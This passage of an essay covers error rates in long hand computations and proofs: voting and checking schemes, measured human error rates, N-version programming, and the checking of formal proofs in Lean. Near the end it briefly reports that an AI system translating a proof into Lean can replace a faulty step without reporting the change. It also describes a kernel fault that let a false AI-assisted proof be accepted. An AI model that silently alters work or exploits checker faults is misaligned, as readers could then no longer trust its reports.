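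Suppose again that each person slips once in 1,000 steps, but that one in 100 of those slips is a common error, which every worker makes at the same place. Common errors then occur once in 100,000 steps, however many people vote. With p equal to 1 in 100,000, the half-success length is 0.69/p, or about 69,000 steps, which takes 24 working days at ten seconds a step. Three people reach about 54,000 steps, because some independent errors still get through. Five reach 69,000, and a million people would do no better. Either group has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million steps without an error.

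A trap can have this effect without catching everyone. In multiplexing, the restoring step moves a bundle towards whichever value most of its copies have. If a trap catches 40 per cent of the clerks, the proportion with the wrong answer falls to 35 and then 28 per cent in the next two rounds, and eventually disappears. If it catches 60 per cent, the proportion rises to 65 and then 72 per cent, and after six rounds 99.8 per cent of the clerks agree on the wrong answer. Adding workers makes these outcomes more certain, so it helps with steps that fewer than half of people get wrong and hurts with steps that most people get wrong.

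A second method helps because it has different traps. Suppose its traps are as common as the first method's but in unrelated places, and that both methods should give the same ten-digit number after every 1,000 steps. A trap causes a mistake in about one 1,000-step stretch out of 100 for each method, and in both methods at once in about one out of 10,000. Even when both results are wrong, two unrelated mistakes are very unlikely to give the same ten digits, so the results disagree in nearly every stretch where a trap causes a mistake. Somebody then has to find the mistake, as Ferguson did with Shanks's missing zero, or use a third method.

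Two real methods are seldom fully independent. If one trap in 100 catches people under both methods, a shared error goes undetected once in 10 million steps, and the half-success length is about 7 million steps. This limit is still a hundred times higher than before. The methods must also not rely on the same tables, a danger Babbage pointed out in his letter.

Someone executing a program has less choice of method than someone calculating pi, because the program fixes the intermediate results. But they can still change how they do each step, for example by adding a column from the bottom up, writing negative numbers in red as Blanch's staff did, or checking a product by its remainder.

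### Voting, or checking and doing it again

An office can also wait until its results agree before continuing. Babbage proposed something similar for his engine. An operator would compare the last number on each page with a value calculated beforehand. If they differed, it would "scarcely be worth the trouble" to look for the cause, and the engine should recalculate the page. This method requires a check and a saved correct state to restart from, which for Babbage was the set of numbers at the top of the page.

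Repeating a step whenever people disagree takes fewer people than voting for the same reliability. If two people do each step, an error goes undetected only when both make the same mistake. If each person makes one mistake per 1,000 steps, this happens at most once in a million steps, a third as often as an error with a vote of three. The pair disagree about once in 500 steps, so repeating adds almost no work. Five people who must all agree let through at most one error in 10^15 steps, which is better than a vote of nine.

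The advantage disappears if comparisons are too far apart. Let s be the chance that one person gets through a stretch without a slip, and suppose that people who slip get different wrong results. Two people both succeed with probability s^2, so on average they do 2/s^2 stretches of work for each one they complete. Three people need only two matching results, which they get with probability 3s^2 − 2s^3, so their average work is 3/(3s^2 − 2s^3). The two amounts are equal when s is 3/4. At one slip per 1,000 steps, two people therefore do less work than three if they compare results at least every 288 steps, and more if they compare less often.

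Keeping the results of failed attempts and calling in one more person at a time until two results match takes even less work, an average of 2/s stretches. Some recent work with language models uses a related rule that requires one answer to lead by a set number of votes. Voting also suits machines that cannot stop to repeat a step, but a person with saved sheets of paper can repeat one and lose only time.

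The largest savings come from checks that take less work than doing the calculation again. Suppose a check takes as long as c steps and a worker uses it after every n steps. The average work per useful step is then

(1 + c/n) / (1 − p)^n.

Checking more often takes more work but leaves less to repeat after a slip. The best number of steps between checks is close to √(c/p), where c is the length of a check in steps and p is the chance of a slip at each step. If a check takes ten steps and there is one slip per 1,000 steps, the best interval is about 100 steps. The total work is then 22 per cent more than with no checking, whereas doing the work three times and taking a majority vote adds 200 per cent.

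A longer computation needs a check that misses fewer errors. Smith and Wrench's remainder check misses about one random error in ten billion. With one slip per 1,000 steps, it would let through about one error in 10^13 steps, giving a 90 per cent chance of completing a trillion steps correctly. A divisor ten times larger would allow a computation ten times as long with the same chance of success, and would add only about one digit to each check, so here too the redundancy grows as the logarithm of the length.

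Restarting from a saved state doesn't help if that state is wrong, as Shanks's 1853 totals were when he resumed in 1873. Repeating a step also helps little with a trap, since a fresh attempt may well fall into it too, as with chi Cephei. If repetition is the only check, the wrong result then passes. With a different kind of check, the result would fail each time. Two failures with the same wrong number suggest a trap, so the next attempt should use another method.

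## Measured rates of human error, from the 1960s to 2026

A group of slow workers can finish a long computation only if they slip rarely, catch most of their slips, and seldom make the same mistakes. Researchers have often measured how many errors people make and how many they catch, but much less often how many they share. Little of this work concerns pencil-and-paper arithmetic. The best evidence comes from clerks entering medical data, people building spreadsheets, and programmers.

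### Copying figures

In many medical trials, clerks type patients' data from paper forms into a computer, and someone later checks a sample for errors. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Clerks who typed each form once got 0.29 per cent of the fields wrong. When staff had to find the information in a patient's medical records, the rate was 6.57 per cent, more than twenty times higher. Interpreting a document seems to cause far more errors than copying from one.

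The rates behind these averages varied widely, from 4 to 650 errors per 10,000 fields in the studies of single typing. Few of the studies were controlled experiments, and they counted errors in different ways. Researchers with low error rates also had more reason to publish them.

Error rates can differ widely within one project. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives results from four sites where staff entered data twice and a supervisor confirmed the errors. One site had 212 errors in 1.43 million entries, and another, Dioro, had 22,479 in 1.06 million, a rate about 140 times higher.

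The errors at Dioro also came in clusters. About 2.1 per cent of the entries were wrong, and each patient's record had about 690 entries. Yet 56 per cent of the 1,533 records had no errors, so the others had an average of 33 each. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one record in a million would have had none. A clerk who skips a page or types a column one line too low could produce these clusters.

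### Calculating and writing formulas

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawai'i has collected studies of spreadsheet errors for decades. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), he puts the usual error rate at 1 to 5 per cent for simple but nontrivial actions, such as calculating, writing, or adding a line to a program. The averages in four large collections of software inspections ranged from 1.9 to 3.7 errors per 100 lines. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone made errors in 3.9 per cent of spreadsheet cells.

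At an error rate of 3.9 per cent, the half-success length is only 17 cells. Spreadsheets in actual use are about as bad as this suggests. Auditors who spent days on each of 85 spreadsheets found errors in 94 per cent of them. The sample may not have been typical, though. Louise Pryor points out that companies may send auditors their most important spreadsheets, which were built with the most care, or the ones they already suspect of having errors.

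A minority of these errors were mechanical, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell. In one of Panko's experiments, 23 per cent of the errors were mechanical, 45 per cent were mistakes of logic, such as using the wrong formula, and 31 per cent were omissions. In another experiment the mechanical share was 3 per cent. If these shares apply to the average error rate of 3.9 per cent, people made mechanical errors in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 cells. That rate is more relevant to a person following written instructions, because whoever wrote the instructions has already chosen the formulas.

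### Rates from expert judgement

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power stations need error rates for many tasks that nobody has measured. The best-known method for estimating them is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Alan Swain developed in the 1960s. Swain and Guttmann described it in a 1980 draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they completed in 1983. An analyst starts with a nominal error rate for each task and multiplies it to allow for the conditions. Panko reproduces some of the multipliers.

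| Stress | Step-by-step task, experienced worker | Step-by-step task, novice | Task needing diagnosis, experienced worker | Task needing diagnosis, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Moderately high | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Hand computation is a step-by-step task, so the largest multiplier here that applies to it is 4. That would raise the clerks' error rate from 0.29 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

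These multipliers are round numbers that rest largely on judgement. There are about fifty methods for estimating human error, according to *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They write that many of the older ones lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect regulators' decisions.

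### Why the rate changes during a long job

Practice reduces errors, but only up to a point. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that clerks' error rates in a vaccine trial in the Philippines took six or seven months to settle. Swain and Guttmann likewise stop counting workers as novices after six months. Panko finds that experienced people usually make about half as many errors as inexperienced ones, and that further experience makes them faster but not much more accurate.

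Tiredness may have a smaller effect than poor equipment. Xing and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced technicians measured voltage and resistance. With digital meters, 4.45 per cent of their readings were wrong before noon and 5.74 per cent in the afternoon. With analogue meters, which are harder to read, the figures were 11.07 and 13.7 per cent. Error rates were about a quarter higher in the afternoon, but more than twice as high with analogue meters as with digital ones. A clearer worksheet might therefore help a human computer more than a shorter day, although this experiment is weak evidence about the effects of weeks of monotonous work.

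Too little work is also a problem, so the handbook doubles error rates under very low stress. In another experiment that Xing and colleagues describe, people supervised several drones for four hours but had something to do only 2 to 10 per cent of the time. They gave the task their full attention for 32 per cent of the session and were distracted for 46 per cent. The researchers measured attention rather than errors. A person doing sums always has a next step, so boredom may affect him less than it affects someone watching a screen.

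People also lose track of what they are holding in mind. In one of Panko's tasks, crews of two would work three eight-hour days to build a wall. In almost all of the omissions, people left out the number of workers, days or hours. An interruption creates a similar risk, because the worker has to remember where he stopped. Turing's imaginary human computer avoids this by writing down how to continue before he leaves his desk.

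### How many errors people catch

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko gives these averages for people checking alone:

| Material | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Text with simple misspellings | 81% |
| Text with more complex misspellings | 66% |
| Spreadsheets | 60% |
| Computer programs | 20–40% |

Garza and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which inspectors missed 16 to 30 per cent of errors.

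An average detection rate is a poor guide to how many errors several checks in a row would catch, because some errors are much harder to see than others. In one study that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60 per cent of them found the easiest, and fewer than 10 per cent found each of the three hardest. If five people read the same page independently, they will all miss an error about 1 per cent of the time when each has a 60 per cent chance of noticing it, and about 59 per cent of the time when each has a 10 per cent chance.

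A second person may also add less than expected. If two people each independently find 60 per cent of the errors, they should find 84 per cent between them. But the Society of Actuaries (2008) reports that Panko found no significant improvement when people worked in pairs, although groups of four raised the detection rate by two-thirds. Members of a pair may notice the same errors, or each may relax because the other is checking. A checker who knows that a colleague has already approved the page is also tempted to relax, but can resist more easily if he has to produce his own result before seeing his colleague's.

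In double data entry, two clerks type the same form separately, a computer lists the differences, and a third person settles them. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* describes this method as far better than reading the data aloud or checking it by eye, even when one clerk types everything twice. This would be expected if most typing errors are random slips, since a person seldom makes the same one twice.

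Yet in the pooled results of Garza and colleagues, double entry still left 0.14 per cent of fields wrong, about half the 0.29 per cent for single entry. If two clerks made errors independently at the single-entry rate, both would be wrong in the same field only about 8 times in a million, far fewer than the 1,400 in a million that remained. Some of the remaining errors may be common errors, but the third person may also have chosen the wrong version, or the form itself may have been wrong. The two averages also come from different studies. Common errors could therefore make up at most about half of the clerks' errors, and probably much less.

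Double entry cannot detect an error when both clerks type the same wrong number, so it cannot measure how often this happens. The West African project reported that its error rate fell to zero after correction, but this means only that the supervisor had settled every difference between the two clerks' entries.

Checks for implausible values can reveal some of these errors, as Blanch's differencing did. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* reports one mistake among 800 ages rechecked at random, and 11 among 416 that a computer filter had flagged as suspicious.

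### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Some questions lead many people to the same wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. According to Panko, about half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A majority vote would not fix this error. The wrong answer is no longer tempting if someone has already turned the question into instructions to subtract 1.00 from 1.10 and halve the result.

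N-version programming is similar to von Neumann's voting gates. Several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority result is taken. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment on shared mistakes, which tested whether the versions do fail independently.

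Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from the 28th program's.

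Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed, whereas Panko finds that spreadsheet users are overconfident. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table compares the published counts with those predicted from each program's own failure rate, assuming independence.

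| In a million tests | Observed | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more programs failed | 1,255 | about 126 |
| Three or more programs failed | 704 | fewer than 1 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | – |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | 37 | about 1 |

Voting in threes therefore cut failures by a factor of about 19, but it would have cut them by a factor of more than 600 if they had been independent.

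Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. The faults they describe suggest that some were shared because different programmers started from the same wrong plan and carried it out correctly. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but can fail with rounded numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. By contrast, one programmer wrote *i* where *j* belonged, a slip that made that program fail 1,297 times.

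### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise with too small a problem and too little testing, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, pairs of students wrote six versions of a flight-control program. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one pair of identical faults, and later testing found one more such pair.

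Knight and Leveson replied to the UCLA group nearly five years after first presenting their results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they argued that the group had counted identical faults instead of measuring how often programs failed together. That count can miss joint failures, because faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that their own programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

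Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, since their critics had published no test of independence. They also cite a larger study, led by NASA, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs and the failures again were not independent. That study led to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), which one of the critics, John Kelly, co-wrote. In that study too, voting in threes greatly reduced the average failure rate, from 0.006 to 0.0002. Stricter methods may still reduce shared failures, as the critics suggested, but showing this would need a controlled comparison.

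Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Voting in threes reduced average failures from 387 to 131, a much smaller improvement than with the students' programs. Many of the AI systems made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

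Using a wider range of authors helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when all five came from the same model.

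### Plausible ranges, and von Neumann's threshold

The students' results also give a rough figure for how much two workers' errors overlap. When one program failed a test, the chance that another program, picked at random, also failed it was about 2 per cent. If programs had failed independently, the chance would have been about 0.05 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is an average over very different pairs, and it describes mistakes in programs rather than slips in arithmetic.

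| Quantity | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fields copied wrongly | 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 50, typically 1 in 350 | Measured in medical data entry |
| Slips in a calculation or formula | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Estimated from Panko's figures |
| All errors in a calculation or formula, including wrong reasoning | 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 | Measured, mainly in spreadsheets and programs |
| Errors caught by one person rereading | 20% to 80% | Measured |
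| Errors caught by doing the work twice and comparing | 50% to nearly all | Lower figure from pooled data entry studies, upper figure from theory |
| Errors that a second worker shares | 2% to 50% | Rough estimate from programs and data entry |

Shanks got about one digit in 10,000 wrong, which is lower than any of the rates for slips given here. But he had already checked his work, and a digit is a smaller unit than a field or a formula.

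The typical error rate for copying, 0.29 per cent, is below von Neumann's limit of 0.73 per cent for votes of three. The copying rate at the worst West African site is above that limit, and so is the whole range of rates for calculations if wrong reasoning is included. All the rates are below 1/6, the exact threshold for formulas built from three-input gates.

But a gate does much less than a person does in one step. Adding two decimal digits and a carry takes several dozen NAND gates. If a person gets one such addition in 100 wrong, and the same work takes 50 gates, the equivalent error rate is about 1 in 5,000 per gate. A fair comparison would therefore put people further below the threshold than the table does.

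Shared errors are a more serious limit. If workers slip once in 350 steps and 2 per cent of the slips are shared by all of them, adding voters cannot raise the half-success length above about 12,000 steps. If half of the slips were shared, the limit would be under 500 steps.

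## Errors in long proofs, from Hume to machine-checked mathematics

A human computer follows instructions that determine what each step should produce, whereas a proof's author chooses each step and the reader has to judge whether it follows from the earlier ones. If people can't trust such judgements over thousands of pages, slow minds may be unable to follow a stronger mind's reasoning even with the whole proof in front of them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume went further and argued that reason, strictly followed, would leave nobody with any confidence in any judgement.

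### Hume's regress

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), granted that the rules of mathematics are certain but observed that people make mistakes in applying them. Anyone who has proved something should therefore believe the result only as strongly as his past record in such matters justifies, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". But his estimate of his own reliability may also be wrong, so he should lower his confidence again. The same goes for his estimate of that second doubt, and so on without end. Hume concluded that nothing would be left of the original belief, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum".

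Hume supported the first stage of his argument with the example of adding a long column of figures. Nobody is completely certain of the total, he argued, but if each addition of two numbers were certain, the total would be too. So even a single addition must be slightly uncertain. Two centuries later, von Neumann likewise assumed that each relay has a small chance of error.

The regress has had a worse reception. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, an article on the argument, the philosopher David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Thomas Reid attacked it too, though he agreed with Hume that reason cannot defend itself.

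Hume's mathematical mistake was to think that the size of the doubts made no difference, when an endless series of reductions can add up to very little. Suppose a mathematician allows a 1 per cent chance that her proof is wrong, another 0.5 per cent for having misjudged that chance, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, halving each time. The doubts add up to 2 per cent, and multiplying 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 and so on leaves her about 98 per cent confident. If every doubt were 1 per cent, her confidence would halve after 69 rounds and keep falling towards zero.

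A new doubt need not lower confidence. Someone who thinks that nine in ten of his proofs are right may be underestimating his accuracy. If his true rate is equally likely to be 85 or 95 per cent, the chance that his next proof is right is still 90 per cent. Hume's multiplication also treats a conclusion as false whenever the reasoning behind it is bad, although a bad proof can have a true conclusion. If worthless reasoning is right half the time, an endless series of 1 per cent doubts lowers confidence to 50 per cent, the same limit as for von Neumann's uncorrected signal.

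Hume wrote that merchants guard against errors by the way they arrange their accounts, which gives them more security than their accountant's skill and experience could. He was probably thinking of double-entry bookkeeping, in which a clerk records each payment in two accounts so that the totals should match. If the clerk writes 540 for 450 in one of them, the totals will differ by 90, but they will still match if he forgets the payment altogether.

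An ordinary written proof has no totals to compare for errors. Hume wrote that a mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over his proof, more confident still when his friends approve, and most confident when the whole learned world does. Until computers could check proofs, mathematicians had few other ways to check them.

### Proofs that experts accepted

In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw.

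Kempe had imagined a smallest map that needs five colours and left one country blank, so that four colours were enough for the rest. To free a colour for the blank country, he swapped two colours throughout a connected patch of the map. A single swap of this kind never gives neighbouring countries the same colour. But when the blank country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps at once, such as red with green in one patch and red with yellow in another. If a green country in the first patch borders a yellow one in the second, the swaps turn both countries red.

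Each of Kempe's swaps is valid alone, but he overlooked what could happen when he combined them, which was an error in reasoning rather than a slip. His readers overlooked it too, so their approval added much less assurance than Hume's account suggests. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, which also stood for eleven years before Julius Petersen found a gap in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976 with a long computer calculation, using an improved version of Kempe's swaps.

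While lecturing around 2000 on a paper he had circulated since 1993, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, discovered that an important lemma in it was false. Other mathematicians had studied and used the paper for years. He was able to use a weaker lemma instead. A theorem that he and Mikhail Kapranov had published around 1990 also turned out to be false. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998 but could not say where the proof went wrong, and Voevodsky did not accept until 2013 that Simpson was right. Voevodsky concluded that experts rarely check a difficult argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. He spent much of his later career on proofs that computers can check.

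Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, with some 250 pages of text and a large amount of computer code and data. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pile of oranges at a greengrocer's. Twelve referees tried to check everything. After about four years they had run out of energy, and they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales then organised a project to write out the proof in a form that a computer could check line by line, and he and his colleagues finished it in 2014.

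The longest test is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All other finite groups are built from the finite simple groups, which the classification lists in full. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, in more than 500 articles covering roughly 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞*, 2026), parts were still missing, and mathematicians filled an important gap only in 2004, with a proof of 1,221 pages.

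In October 2026 the company Axiom published a computer-checked version of the whole classification. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems the company found in the original articles were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but that 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the unbalanced group theorem, one of the main components of the classification. Its 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The theorem is true, but it needed a new proof.

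Thirty-four noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages is about one in every 440. If they fell at random, a published argument of about 300 pages would have an even chance of containing none, and one of 15,000 pages would almost certainly contain at least one. Yet the classification is correct, and so were nearly all the pages around each problem. This is probably because mathematicians also test their conclusions against examples and other results, so a faulty step often connects two true statements. The theorem of Kapranov and Voevodsky is an exception, because its conclusion was false.

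A long proof also has many more statements than its longest chain of dependent ones. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a project at Tsinghua University that had earlier formalized part of the classification. It contained 30,298 statements, but the longest chain in which each depended on the one before had 458. An error in one statement can affect only those that depend on it, and a new proof of that statement repairs them all.

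Short papers contain errors too. For *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed them all. One of the five was his own paper, which contained a calculation he had long been unsure of, so the sample was not random. The AI may also have missed errors.

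### Trust through use

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by working with it, not because someone has written out every logical step. Mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, teach it, and use the theorem in other work, where a false result would probably cause trouble. The three were attacking the idea that programmers should prove their programs correct. They wrote that such proofs are long and dull, so nobody would discuss or reuse them, and there would therefore be little reason to believe them.

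The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". James Fetzer replied in 1988 that acceptance by other people does not make a proof valid, but he agreed that proofs cannot guarantee how programs will behave, because they are about abstract programs and computers are physical objects that can fail.

The history of the classification partly supports De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. Group theorists relied on it for decades, and it turned out to be right despite errors in its proof. But use exposes errors slowly, and only in results that people use. De Millo and his co-authors cited an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year and ignore most of them. Shanks's wrong decimals of pi went uncorrected for so long because nobody used them.

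Their point about dull proofs is also right about human readers, as Hales's exhausted referees showed. It is no longer an objection to long proofs in general, because a machine can check them instead.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. For example:

1. 2 is even. (Given.)
2. For every number n, if n is even, then n + 2 is even. (Given.)
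3. If 2 is even, then 2 + 2 is even. (Line 2, with 2 in place of n.)
4. 2 + 2 is even. (Lines 1 and 3.)

To check line 3, the program puts 2 in place of n in line 2 and compares the result with line 3, symbol by symbol. To check line 4, it confirms that line 3 has the form "if A, then B", that line 1 is A, and that line 4 is B. Neither check uses the meaning of "even". A person could do the same work with a pencil, much as Blanch's staff added columns without knowing what they were calculating.

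Checking a proof is therefore a kind of execution, but it tolerates slips much better than computing a number does. When Shanks dropped a zero, the wrong digits that followed looked just like correct ones. If someone miswrites a line of a formal proof, the line will almost always fail to match the rule, and the checker will stop there. A slip by the checker does harm only if it lets a wrong line through.

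Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. People and AI systems use it to write proofs with the help of complicated software, but *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small component called the kernel has to accept every proof. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes Robin Milner's older design, in which the rest of the program can create a theorem only by having the kernel apply one of its rules. Faults elsewhere may then stop the program from finding a proof but cannot make it accept a false one, so trust in a theorem depends on the kernel, regardless of the proof's length.

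Longer proofs still take more time and memory to check. An Anthropic model wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to check it on his own computer, the computer ran out of memory. He succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

Checking formal proofs by hand would take far longer than by machine, but many people could share the work. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one kernel checks Lean's main library of mathematics in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. That is on the order of a trillion machine instructions, or about 950,000 years of work for one person with a pencil. A person who compared whole symbols would need fewer steps. Different people could also check different theorems at the same time, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. In the best case, a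 million people would need about a year.

### When the checker is wrong

Kernels can have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd, will always eventually produce 1. The disproof was invalid because the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report.

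Lean users can run a proof through separately written checkers in case the kernel is faulty, but the main one, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel had skipped, but an unrelated fault made it accept that part anyway. The disproof combined this fault with the kernel's. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its author had adapted that code from it.

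Paulson writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. De Moura answers that independent checking still works, because the disproof needed two different faults, and the developers of nanoda, the independent checker, had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Both observations are correct, but multiplying the two checkers' error rates does not give the chance that both will fail. Two clerks rarely make a mistake at the same place by chance, while someone looking for a false proof that two checkers will accept can search for the places where both fail. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a fault without being asked.

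The AI model Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, and has since proved that it cannot accept a contradiction. This looks like Hume's regress, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and the proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also be faulty, so con-leche has a version in a second programming language. But each further doubt concerns a narrower kind of failure. For a false theorem to get through now, the other checkers would have to accept it, and either con-leche would have to be faulty despite its proof or its compiler would have to fail in just the right way.

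### Getting the statement right

A perfect checker can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn that a Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. They add that people have to read the statement to know what it means.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, shows how Fermat's Last Theorem could be misstated in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The statement is then false, because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be noticed. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone wrote the condition on n as "at least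 3 and less than 3", no number would meet it, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

The statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, though it can still be long. To understand what Axiom proved about finite simple groups, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, or one in every 7,700 lines of the project. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. If the definition of one group were wrong, that group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

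Other work may build on these definitions, so a wrong one could spread as the errors in Vlacq's logarithms did. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage.

The largest batch of AI proofs shows that the Lean code accompanying a manuscript may not cover its main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. About 45 per cent came with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that had code, the code did not state the manuscript's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript proves a conjecture in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

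A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, although a wrong sign is the kind of error that Lean's kernel catches.

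Even when Lean has checked the right theorem, the written proof may give a different argument from the one Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down, and finds that the two do not correspond. An AI system translating a proof into Lean can replace a faulty step with a sound one without reporting the change, and Lean will accept the result. The paper also proves that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though this does not mean that any particular translation is wrong. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but someone who reads only the written version to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

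### Understanding a proof that an AI found

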